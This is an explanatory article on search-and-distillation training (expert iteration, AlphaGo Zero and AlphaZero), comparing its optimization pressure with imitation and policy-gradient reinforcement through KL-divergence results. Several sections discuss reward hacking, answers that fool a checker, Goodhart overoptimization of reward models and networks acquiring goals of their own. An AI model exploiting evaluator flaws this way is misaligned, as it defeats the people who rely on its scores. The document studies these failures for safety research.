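# Search and distillation as an intermediate level of optimization pressure

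## What a search-and-distillation loop is, and why it is placed between imitation and reinforcement

Search and distillation is a method of training AI systems. A program generates many options, scores them and picks the best. A neural network then learns to produce that pick without the scoring. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The best-known examples are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, programs for Go, chess and shogi from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The method interests AI safety researchers because it appears to fall between training a network to copy people and rewarding a network directly for results, though whether it does depends on what one measures. Many of these researchers regard direct reward as a likely source of unintended behaviour.

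### Terms

A policy is a function that maps a situation to a probability for each possible action. In a board game, the situation is the position and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action can be a whole answer. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for outputs or weight settings that score well on some measure.

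Search means generating several options for one situation, scoring them and choosing among them before acting. The evaluator, which does the scoring, may be a hand-written formula, a value network (which predicts who will win from a given position), a reward model (which predicts how highly people would rate an answer) or a program that checks answers. The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Go programs more often use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations by repeated simulation. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, preferring moves that have done well so far and moves with few visits, and adds a new position at the end. The program then evaluates that position and uses the result to update the average score of every move on the path. When the simulations run out, it plays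 the move with the most visits.

The evaluator's score is an estimate of the ground truth that matters, such as who won the game or whether the answer is right. Selecting too hard on this estimate leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. For example, a reward model might judge answers well overall but slightly overrate long ones. Keeping the higher-scored of two answers will mostly keep the better one, but keeping the top one of ten thousand will tend to produce something very long, because the winner among so many candidates probably won partly because the evaluator overrated it.

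Amplification uses extra computation, for instance on search, to make a policy stronger for one decision. Distillation trains a policy to give immediately the answer that a computationally intensive procedure reached.

Direct outcome reinforcement does without a search to imitate. The policy acts, a reward arrives, and a policy gradient changes the weights so that whatever the policy did before a high reward becomes more likely. The classic version is an algorithm named REINFORCE. For an episode with actions a₁ … a_T in situations s₁ … s_T and a final reward R, it changes the weights θ by

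θ ← θ + α · R · Σₜ ∇θ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

where p is the policy's probability for the action it took and α sets the size of the step. The gradient points in the direction that makes those actions more likely. A positive R moves the weights that way and a negative R moves them the opposite way. All the actions in the episode share the same R, so a blunder in a game that the program went on to win gets the same encouragement as the winning move.

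Inner misalignment can occur even when the training score is correct. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that rate highly on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through settings of the weights. The trained network might be one too, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors or competently go to the red objects, because both goals earned full reward in training. The reward was correct, so a better evaluator would not have helped. The paper distinguishes this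 problem from outer alignment, which concerns whether the training objective matches what the programmers wanted.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, set out the loop in general form and named it expert iteration. The search is the expert and the network is the apprentice. One round has four steps:

1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
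2. The expert searches each position and records its choice.
3. A new apprentice trains on the pairs of position and choice until it predicts the expert well.
4. The program builds a new expert by placing the new apprentice inside the search, where it directs effort toward promising moves, scores positions, or does both.

The positions come from the apprentice's own games, partly because those games take little compute to generate and partly because the apprentice then trains on the kind of position it will meet when it plays on its own. The pace of improvement depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice it is built from, which caps the gain from a single round, and on how far the next apprentice falls short of the expert it copies.

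Anthony and colleagues tested the two halves of the loop separately before joining them. They used the game Hex on a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The starting expert was MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move and no neural network. It evaluated each new position by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording the winner.

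For distillation, two networks learned from 100,000 positions that the search had analysed. One learned to predict the move the search chose. The other learned to predict the share of simulations the search had spent on each move, so if one move received 6,000 of 10,000 visits and another 3,500, the network would learn 60% and 35%. Both networks chose a different move from the search in about 47% of positions, but the one that learned the shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. (Elo is the rating scale used in chess; a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of games.) The shares carry information about which mistakes are serious. If the search found two moves nearly equal, confusing them is penalized only slightly in training and does little harm in a game.

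Training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, drawn from the apprentice's own play, added another 120 points. The finished network then won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had learned from. That margin is too small to show that either was better, but the network chose each move in a single pass, while the search ran 10,000 simulations. Distillation does not always work this well. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari video games in which a network trained on 800,000 search decisions still played far worse than the search.

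Next they put the network back into the search. Plain MCTS ranks a move a in position s by its average result plus a bonus for moves it has rarely tried:

r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c·√(log n(s) / n(s,a))

Here n counts visits, r adds up results and c is a constant. The guided search adds the term w·p(a|s)/(n(s,a)+1), where p(a|s) is the apprentice's probability for the move and w was set to 100. This term shrinks as visits accumulate, so the network's probabilities determine where the search looks early on and the simulated results take over later. The guided search beat plain search in 97% of games. Running the network made the search about half as fast, so a fair comparison gives plain search twice as many simulations. That doubling let plain search beat its original version in only 56% of games, which suggests that most of the gain came from the network's guidance on where to search.

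With the two halves joined, the apprentices from late in training comfortably outplayed the experts from early in training. The policy ended up past the teachers it began with, which ordinary imitation of a fixed expert would not be expected to achieve. (In the same experiments the loop also learned faster than REINFORCE.)

### The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero loop

DeepMind developed the same idea independently and on a far larger scale. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero from random weights and gave it the rules of Go but no human games. A single network takes the board position and returns a probability p for every move and a value v, an estimate of who will win.

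In each position of a training game the program runs an MCTS of 1,600 simulations. The move probabilities steer the simulations toward plausible moves. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value output scores it, with no random play to the end of the game. The search returns its own move probabilities π, based on how often it visited each move, and the program picks its move from them. At the end of the game the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position from the game goes into storage with its π and its z, and the network trains on the stored positions to reduce the loss

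(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term falls as the network predicts results better, and the logarithm term falls as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The last term keeps the weights small. The retrained network then guides the next games.

The value output learns from game results, while the policy output learns to imitate the search. If Black loses a game, the value output learns that Black's positions led to −1. The policy output still learns to reproduce Black's searches, because the game result z does not appear in its target. Under REINFORCE, the loss would have made all of Black's moves less likely, including the good ones.

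Game results still affect the policy indirectly. They train the value output, which scores positions in the search, and the policy is trained to match the search's output. Results also affect the policy in smaller ways. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the actual result. The two outputs share most of one network, so each correction to the value prediction also changes weights that the policy depends on. AlphaGo Zero also selected weights by outcome in a crude way, by letting a newly trained network take over the generation of training games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, the version for several games, which dropped this test and always played with the latest weights. AlphaZero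 also scored draws as 0, which Go had not required, but otherwise kept the same targets.

The first AlphaGo used many of the same parts but was trained differently. According to Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero paper, its policy network learned from human expert moves and then improved by policy gradient. A separate value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. DeepMind combined the networks with MCTS only after this training, for use in actual play, so the policy never learned from the search. In the version that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the value network trained on the results of fast games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself. AlphaGo Zero was the first version to put the search fully inside the training loop. Programs that look alike in play can therefore have very different training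 histories, and the training history is what matters for questions about the goals a network has learned.

*Simulation-based Search* (Silver and Barreto, 2022) describes the common structure in more general terms. An evaluation step moves the value estimates closer to the results the current policy would get. An improvement step uses those estimates to produce a policy that does at least as well in every situation. When the values are exact and the steps cover every situation repeatedly, alternating them leads to the best possible policy. A network cannot represent every policy exactly, so after each improvement the algorithm moves the network toward the nearest policy it can represent, which is the distillation step. When a network's estimates replace the true values, the guarantee no longer holds, and an "improved" policy may be worse.

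### From imitation to outcome reinforcement

Methods for getting good behaviour out of a program form a rough range, according to how directly results shape the policy.

Imitation of humans lies at one end of the range. As a comparison for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves, which it did correctly in 60.4% of test positions. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, predicted human moves less accurately but was beating the imitation network within a day of starting to train. Imitation favours a move because people play it, so it favours winning moves only to the extent that people trying to win have played them.

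The next level is search at run time with no training. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the 2016 version of the chess engine Stockfish both worked this way. They searched enormous numbers of continuations and scored them with features that chess experts had devised and carefully weighted. Best-of-n with a fixed language model is the same kind of procedure. The selection can be strong, but it applies only to one move or answer and leaves any underlying policy unchanged.

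Search plus distillation adds training. The search still selects, but the policy is now trained on what it selects, and the updated policy guides later searches. Direct outcome reinforcement, at the far end of the scale, uses the reward to update the weights directly, without a search selecting the training targets.

The terms used in the literature do not match this ordering from imitation to reinforcement. DeepMind describes AlphaGo Zero as learning by reinforcement alone, and Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration as a reinforcement learning algorithm. Silver and Barreto count both a policy gradient and the choice of the highest-valued move as kinds of improvement step. Search and distillation are therefore better contrasted with direct outcome reinforcement, which is only part of what people call reinforcement learning.

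Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, gives one reason to think the contrast matters for safety. He wrote that reinforcement learners optimize a reward function, and that nobody knows where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero instead repeats an improvement procedure until it approaches a fixed point, a policy that the procedure no longer changes. If some procedure made a policy more capable while keeping it aligned, repeating it might yield a policy both powerful and aligned. Christiano said that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not meet this condition, but he hoped that other ways of amplifying a policy, such as letting it think for longer, would.

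### Three senses of "intermediate"

The claim that search plus distillation applies an intermediate level of pressure could mean at least three things, and they can come apart.

Calling search and distillation "intermediate" could be a claim about how much selection the method applies. A natural measure is KL divergence, which gives, in nats, how far a policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy. For best-of-n this distance can grow no faster than the logarithm of n, so a single round is fairly gentle. A loop is harder to measure because each round starts from the policy that the last one produced. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain from each iteration as small, but the program's first three-day run included 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move, and ended very far from the random play it started with. Whether the method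 is mild therefore depends on whether we consider one round or the whole run, and on whether we compare it with a policy gradient at equal computation, equal distance from the starting policy or equal ability.

The claim could also be about where selection acts. Search alone selects among outputs and does not change the weights. Direct outcome reinforcement changes the weights in whatever direction earns more reward. A search-and-distillation loop first selects outputs, then changes the weights to reproduce them. This difference matters for inner misalignment, which is a property of a trained network. An explicit game search already counts as an optimizer under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use, but its objective is in an evaluator that programmers can identify and replace. A network that imitates the search might learn many habits, or it might learn to plan toward some goal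 of its own, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy of the imitation alone.

The boundary between outputs and weights is also not always clear. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for Hex that uses REINFORCE on simulated play to adjust a copy of the policy network to the current position. The search starts again from the original weights in the next game. The main network then learns by imitating the search's choices, as in any expert iteration, so reinforcement updates only the temporary weights.

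Finally, "intermediate" could describe the signal, meaning whether the policy learns from a learned estimate or from the outcome itself. AlphaZero's policy learns from a search that relies mostly on value estimates, and the outcomes correct those estimates. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau, 2023) points out that the search improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate for the positions in its tree, and that their accuracy depends on which positions the network was trained on. A search can easily reach positions unlike those. So learning from an estimate may shield the policy from the raw reward, but it also creates the conditions for overoptimization.

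The training method does not determine whether the signal is a real outcome or a learned estimate. The first Hex expert of Anthony, Tian and Barber scored positions by the real winners of random games, without a learned evaluator. Policy Gradient Search multiplies its REINFORCE updates by a value network's estimate. Language models can also receive policy-gradient training against a reward model, which is an estimate too. A comparison between a distilled search and a policy gradient isolates the effect of the method only if both use the same signal.

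The question about search and distillation is really three questions. For the same gain in ability, does the loop select less strongly for a high score than direct outcome reinforcement does? Is a network less likely to acquire a goal of its own if it learns to copy a search's choices than if rewards update its weights directly? And when a learned evaluator comes between the outcome and the policy, does it reduce the optimization pressure, or does it mainly add errors that the search will find and the policy will then learn?

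## Mathematical results on how much selection each method applies

We can partly answer mathematically whether a search-and-distillation loop selects less strongly than direct outcome reinforcement. Several of these methods have exact formulas for their target policies, so we can compare how far each method moves the policy from its starting point. The formulas describe only what a policy outputs, not how the network computes it.

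### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Suppose a language model answers one prompt, and the evaluator never gives two answers the same score. We can replace each score with a rank u, the share of the model's answers that score no higher. An answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the answers the model would write. If every possible answer is individually improbable, the ranks of random answers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

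The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹, where a single draw has a density of 1. The KL divergence is the average of the log of that ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns:

KL = E[log(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]

For the top of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

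This comes to about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The growth is slow because each extra nat requires nearly three times as many draws.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats this distance as the amount of optimization done. It also shows that if a program keeps drawing until an answer passes some test, the KL divergence is minus the log of the pass rate. A test that only the top sixteenth of answers pass therefore gives a divergence of 2.8 nats. Best-of-16 gives a smaller divergence because it selects less strictly, and its winner comes from the top sixteenth only about 64% of the time.

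Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula, which many papers had treated as always exact, is an upper bound, and that it is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For a model whose most likely answer has a probability of one in a billion, this limit is 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. At n = 60,000 the formula gives 10 nats but could overshoot by as much as 7, so the guarantee is much less useful.

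Their example of a large gap is a fair coin, with heads scoring 1 and tails 0. Best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.8 at n = 16 and keeps growing. In general, the distance levels off at −log p, where p is the probability that the original model gave the top-scoring answer. The formula is therefore much more accurate for essays and long proofs than for multiple-choice questions.

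Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the evaluator. This limit is already 94% for n = 16. Raising n from 16 to 60,000 adds 8 nats but at most 6 percentage points to this win rate, so most of the additional selection is among answers that the evaluator already rates near the top.

The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n cannot make any single answer more than n times as likely as it was. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact best-of-n probabilities, allowing for repeated answers, and the same limit follows from that expression. KL divergence sets no such limit on individual answers because it is an average.

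### What repeated rounds add up to

If the evaluator stays fixed and the network copies the search's output distribution perfectly, K rounds of best-of-n are the same as one round of best-of-n^K, as Sessa and colleagues point out. After one round, an answer falls below the original rank u with probability uⁿ. The second round takes the best of n draws from this new policy, so this probability becomes (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the power n². After K rounds, the exponent is n^K.

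Four rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to best-of-65,536, which is about 10.1 nats from the starting policy. The equivalence still holds if answers can repeat, but 10.1 nats is then an upper bound. Each round moves the policy only 1.8 nats from the previous one, for a sum of 7.3 nats over the four rounds. KL divergence is not additive, so a sequence of small steps can end further from the start than the sum of the steps.

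Sessa and colleagues tested repeated rounds of best-of-n distillation on a news summarization task. They trained some models to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of a fixed starting policy, and others to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 of an "anchor", a copy of the policy that they refreshed every 1,000 training steps. Scores levelled off with the fixed policy, sooner for smaller n, but kept rising with the moving anchor. When the team plotted score rank against KL divergence from the original policy, both groups followed essentially the same curve. Repeated small rounds therefore let the policy move further along the curve, but did not give a higher score at the same divergence. The result comes from one task and one evaluator, but it agrees with the algebra.

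A similar result holds for policy-gradient training with a KL penalty, which usually maximizes the expected score r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If each round uses the previous round's result as its reference, the factors multiply, so K rounds give a total factor of exp(K·r/β), the same as one round with a penalty of β/K. For example, suppose the original policy's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1. One round raises the average score by 1 and produces a policy with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the original. Four rounds raise the average by 4 and the divergence to 8 nats.

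Best-of-n is a case of the same reweighting. Its density n·uⁿ⁻¹ equals n·exp((n − 1)·log u), so it treats log u as the reward and sets 1/β to n − 1. Its rounds compound faster than those of ordinary exponential reweighting because each new round ranks answers against the improved policy. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes best-of-n more robust to flaws in the evaluator, because an absurdly high score counts for no more than first place and because the logarithm penalizes bad answers more than it rewards excellent ones. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses a softer procedure that draws n candidates and then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. The procedure approaches best-of-n as the preference for high scores grows, and it reduces to an ordinary draw when there is no preference.

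A penalty that ties each policy to the previous one therefore slows the process but does not change where it ends up. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how this problem arises in image generators. Some training methods for these models use a reference that follows the current model. If it follows too closely, the drift accumulates and can increase exploitation of the evaluator's flaws. To counter this, they add a second penalty that ties the model to the fixed, original one.

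Real loops depart from these assumptions. The network copies imperfectly and may miss rare answers that a true best-of-65,536 would find. AlphaZero also retrains its evaluator between rounds, so a move that ranked high in one round may rank low in the next. The equivalence is most useful as a warning about loops that keep the same reward model throughout.

### Filtered imitation as a policy gradient

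With a pass/fail evaluator, the resemblance to reinforcement goes down to the individual weight update. Let p(x) be the probability that the policy π gives a passing answer to prompt x. This is the sum of π(y|x) over all passing answers y. Taking the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the weights gives

∇ log p(x) = (1/p(x))·Σ ∇π(y|x) = (1/p(x))·Σ π(y|x)·∇ log π(y|x)

where both sums run over passing answers. Dividing π(y|x) by p(x) gives the probability of y among answers that pass, so the right-hand side is the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over accepted answers. An imitation step on accepted answers follows exactly this average. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure follows ∇p(x), which is the same vector multiplied by p(x). On a single prompt, the first imitation step and the policy-gradient step thus point in the same direction.

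Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use this identity to compare methods for training language models on problems with checkable answers. Imitating accepted answers performs gradient ascent on the average of log p(x) across prompts, where p(x) is the success rate on prompt x. For REINFORCE, the objective is the average of p(x). For GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, it is approximately the average of the arcsine of the square root of p(x). All three objectives increase with p(x), so a policy flexible enough to reach the maximum of any of them would produce only passing answers.

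The methods weight prompts differently. If the policy solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time, the logarithm multiplies the gradient, relative to REINFORCE, by 2 on the first and by 100 on the second. Idealized GRPO multiplies it by 2 and about 10. Imitating successes therefore gives more weight to nearly impossible problems, where a pass is perhaps more likely to come from luck or a flaw in the checker.

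However, the same method can distribute pressure across prompts differently depending on how the program handles the samples. If the program draws eight answers per prompt and skips prompts where all eight fail, Davis and Recht's formula implies a multiplier of only 7.7 on the harder problem. If it pools all accepted answers and weights them equally, the multiplier is 1 on both problems and the first step is exactly REINFORCE.

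GRPO also differs from imitation in giving failed answers negative weight instead of none. With two passes among eight answers, it assigns each pass about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. This only partly separates imitation from reinforcement, because plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 also gives failures no weight, and subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Probabilities must sum to 1, so making passing answers more likely makes the rest less likely even without negative weights. The negative weights matter with small samples, where they lower the probability of the particular mistakes sampled.

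Policy gradients and imitation differ most after the first step. A policy gradient samples new answers from the updated policy, while imitation spends the whole round training toward the old policy's answers with the failures removed. Training can approach that target, but nothing pushes it further until the next round. If the checker is pass/fail and the copying is perfect, later rounds also change nothing, because every answer already passes. For example, suppose a policy originally gives correct answers 10% of the time and wrong answers that fool the checker 1% of the time. After one perfect round, the shares are 91% and 9%, and they stay there in later rounds. With a graded evaluator, later rounds can keep changing the policy, because one answer can always score higher than another.

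Imitation can also fall short of its target. Sessa and colleagues trained policies toward the same best-of-8 distribution using two methods. The imitation method penalized the policy for missing answers that best-of-8 would return. The other method penalized it for producing answers that best-of-8 would avoid, using a policy gradient with the log rank as the reward. On the summarization task, pure imitation lagged behind in score rank. Imitation applied less pressure here because the network had not fully matched the search. If it had, both methods would have produced the same policy.

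Neither approach can create a first success, because both redistribute probability among outputs that the policy already produces at least occasionally. Davis and Recht stress that if the starting model never produces a correct answer and the engineer cannot supply one, no refinement of the policy gradient will help.

### What the visit counts of AlphaZero optimize

Tree search does not draw complete answers and keep the best, so it needs a separate analysis. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, supplied one. At each position, AlphaZero's search picks the move a with the highest value of

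Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N/(1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average evaluation found for the move so far, P(a) is the network's prior probability for it, n(a) is its visit count, N is the total number of visits and c is an exploration constant. Engineers designed this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues proved that each choice it makes is the one that most quickly improves a particular objective, and that the shares of visits therefore track the policy y that maximizes

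Σ Q(a)·y(a) − λ·KL(P, y), with λ = c·√N/(A + N)

where A is the number of legal moves. The first term rewards moves with high evaluations and the second penalizes departures from the network's prior. As simulations accumulate, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the search relies more on its evaluations and less on the prior. The maximizing policy gives each move a probability of λ·P(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1.

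In an example position with two moves, the network gives the first a prior of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The search values the first at 0, a draw, and the second at 1, a win. With c = 1.25, λ is 0.170 after 50 simulations and 0.044 after 800. Solving for α gives the shares below, both for this case and for one where the second move is valued at only 0.1.

| Simulations | λ | Share of second move, valued at 1 | Share of second move, valued at 0.1 |
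|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 85% | 19% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 96% | 63% |

Best-of-n would treat the two versions of the second move identically, because it uses only the order of the scores. Tree search responds to the size of the advantage and stays close to the prior when the advantage is small. It also applies fairly little selection for the computation it uses. From the same prior, best-of-18 would choose the second move 85% of the time and best-of-31 would choose it 96% of the time, so running sixteen times as many simulations had about the same effect as increasing n from 18 to 31.

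Part of this restraint comes from the direction of the KL term. Policy optimization usually penalizes KL(y, P), with the new policy first, which leads to the exponential reweighting described earlier. At the value of λ for 50 simulations, that penalty would already put 98% of the probability on the second move. AlphaZero's search uses the reverse, KL(P, y), which becomes very large when the new policy gives almost no probability to a move the prior favours. The search therefore keeps returning to the first move long after it looks worse.

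Now suppose that the value of 1 is wrong and the second move actually loses, so its true value is −1. The prior policy would have scored −0.1 on average. The search's policy scores −0.85 after 50 simulations and −0.96 after 800, while its score according to the evaluator keeps rising. Distillation then makes 96% the move's new prior probability. If the error persists, another search of 800 simulations raises that probability to 99.8%. The regularization then offers little protection, because it keeps the policy close to a prior that already favors the losing move.

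In a board game, deeper simulations may expose the value network's error, and training on the losses that follow from the bad move will correct it. A search and distillation loop that uses a fixed reward model for text has no equivalent source of correction.

The bound on the gap between visit shares and the optimal policy assumes that the optimal policy stays fixed, but Q and λ change throughout a real search. Grill and colleagues tested the connection by replacing the visit shares with the exact solution of the objective. The modified program outperformed the original on Atari video games and continuous control tasks. The benefit was largest when simulations were few, as we would expect if visit counts coarsely approximate the solution.

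Their framework covers policy gradients as well as tree search. A regularized policy gradient takes one step toward the solution of a problem of this general form, while search followed by distillation trains the policy toward an approximate solution. Search and distillation can therefore require a larger change at a single decision than a policy-gradient step.

### Why a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety

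Keeping KL divergence small limits the danger in only one case, when true quality lies between 0 and some maximum. Aminian and colleagues show that average quality can then rise or fall by at most that maximum times √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, this limit is a tenth of the range. At the 1.8 nats of best-of-16, it is 96% of the range, so the bound gives almost no assurance at distances that people use.

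When scores are unbounded, even a tight limit on a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy may not limit the evaluator's score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the evaluator's score as V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

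The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. This raises the average score by at least about c, because the answers with probability c/t all score above t. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (c/t)·log(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. If the scores have a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

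For example, suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives an extreme answer 1% of the time, gains about 15 points on average and moves only 0.15 nats from the original policy. With t = 1,000,000, it gains the same 15 points but moves only 0.0003 nats. If scores instead exceeded t with probability e^(−t), the policy would move about 10 nats at either value of t.

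If the extreme scores come from error and true utility has a light tail, a policy this close to its starting point has almost the same average utility as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. In the theorem, utility fails to improve while the score becomes arbitrarily high. For utility to fall, a further condition would have to hold, such as extreme answers doing harm.

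Kwa and colleagues extend the result to threshold selection, which is closer to search. Here a program keeps only answers that score above a threshold, and the threshold keeps rising. If error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the surviving answers returns to that of unselected ones. If the error's tail is light enough and true utility has no upper limit, the surviving answers become arbitrarily good. Search therefore has the same problem as reinforcement learning when error is heavy-tailed, because the highest scores are then nearly always due to error.

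However, the problem can arise sooner under a KL limit alone than under best-of-n. In the example with t = 1,000, the constructed policy makes extreme answers ten million times as likely as before, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. One round of best-of-16 can make them at most 16 times as likely, and four perfect rounds at most 65,536 times. A small number of best-of-n rounds therefore gives a guarantee about rare, extreme errors that a KL bound does not. This guarantee weakens with every round and covers only errors that the starting policy rarely produces.

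The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and by running an automated search for high-scoring ones. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed. Giving the best text from that search 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the score by only about 0.026 points, so it was a very poor exploit by this measure. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future evaluators may behave differently. In the comments on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one reader asked why anyone should expect error to have a heavier tail than utility, and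 a reply pointed to the very high values that reward hacking often reaches in reinforcement learning.

Light tails do not guarantee safety either, because the favourable theorems also assume that error is independent of utility. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator's errors have twice that standard deviation on middling answers but are zero on very good or very bad ones. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling answers, and average utility never rises more than one standard deviation above the starting mean, however hard the selection. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured declines in true quality, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed.

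Game results and pass/fail checks are bounded, so they cannot be heavy-tailed. Bounded scores can still allow the error in the two-move example, where a value no greater than 1 was enough to make a losing move dominate.

### The sense of "intermediate" that the mathematics supports

The case for calling the optimization pressure "intermediate" is good for a single round. A programmer can calculate in advance how far one round of best-of-n moves from the starting policy and the most it can amplify any output's probability. The network then trains to imitate a fixed target, and the programmer can inspect the policy or replace the evaluator before the next round. A policy gradient could be just as gentle with a small enough step and a fixed number of updates, but the method itself does not impose those limits.

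The same claim fails for the whole loop. With a fixed graded evaluator, selection grows stronger with each round, so its final strength depends on the number of rounds. A run of search and distillation can therefore apply less pressure than a policy-gradient run, or much more.

The results also give little support to the idea that imitation protects a policy from the evaluator's signal. On a pass/fail task, the first update for each prompt has the same direction under imitation and reinforcement, and both methods make answers that fool the checker more likely. The results concern only a network's outputs, so they don't settle which goals it acquires.

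## Arguments over what a searching system optimizes

Two systems can give the same answers and still work differently inside. One may compute each answer afresh by comparing alternatives, while the other produces something like the answers it saw in training. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters for safety. They also disagree about whether AlphaZero, which does both, optimizes the game result or only its own estimate of the result.

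### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge distinguished direct from amortized optimization in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), which he wrote at the company Conjecture. Direct optimization, such as MCTS, works out the best response to each new situation when it arises. Amortized optimization trains a network to map situations to good solutions, using a dataset of examples. Building the dataset and training on it take a lot of compute, but each later answer takes little, so the initial compute is spread over many uses.

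A commenter under the post put the distinction into two formulas. In situation x, a direct optimizer returns

g(x) = argmin L(y), over all actions y that it can consider

where L measures how bad an action is in that situation. An amortized optimizer returns

g(x) = f(x; φ*), where φ* = argmin E[L(y, f(x; φ))], over all weight settings φ

Here f is the network, E averages over the pairs (x, y) in the dataset, and L measures how far the network's answer is from the stored solution y. The direct optimizer minimizes over actions at every decision, whereas the amortized optimizer finishes minimizing over weights before anyone uses it.

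With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best action, while an amortized optimizer would only reproduce the distribution of solutions in its data as well as possible. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contain only people's guesses about what such a book might say, so a model that fits the data better will reproduce those guesses more faithfully.

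Millidge gives several reasons to think that amortized systems are safer. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart from its past behaviour without limit, because a deeper search may find a plan unlike any it has used. An amortized system can depart only as far as its network generalizes, and he doubts that current networks generalize accurately far outside their training data. An amortized system also needs many examples to become capable (a chess network needs millions of games, while a search needs only the rules and a lot of computation), so a sudden jump in ability is less likely. Finally, extra computation makes an amortized system fit its data more closely. If the data give little probability to dangerous actions, a closer fit should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly.

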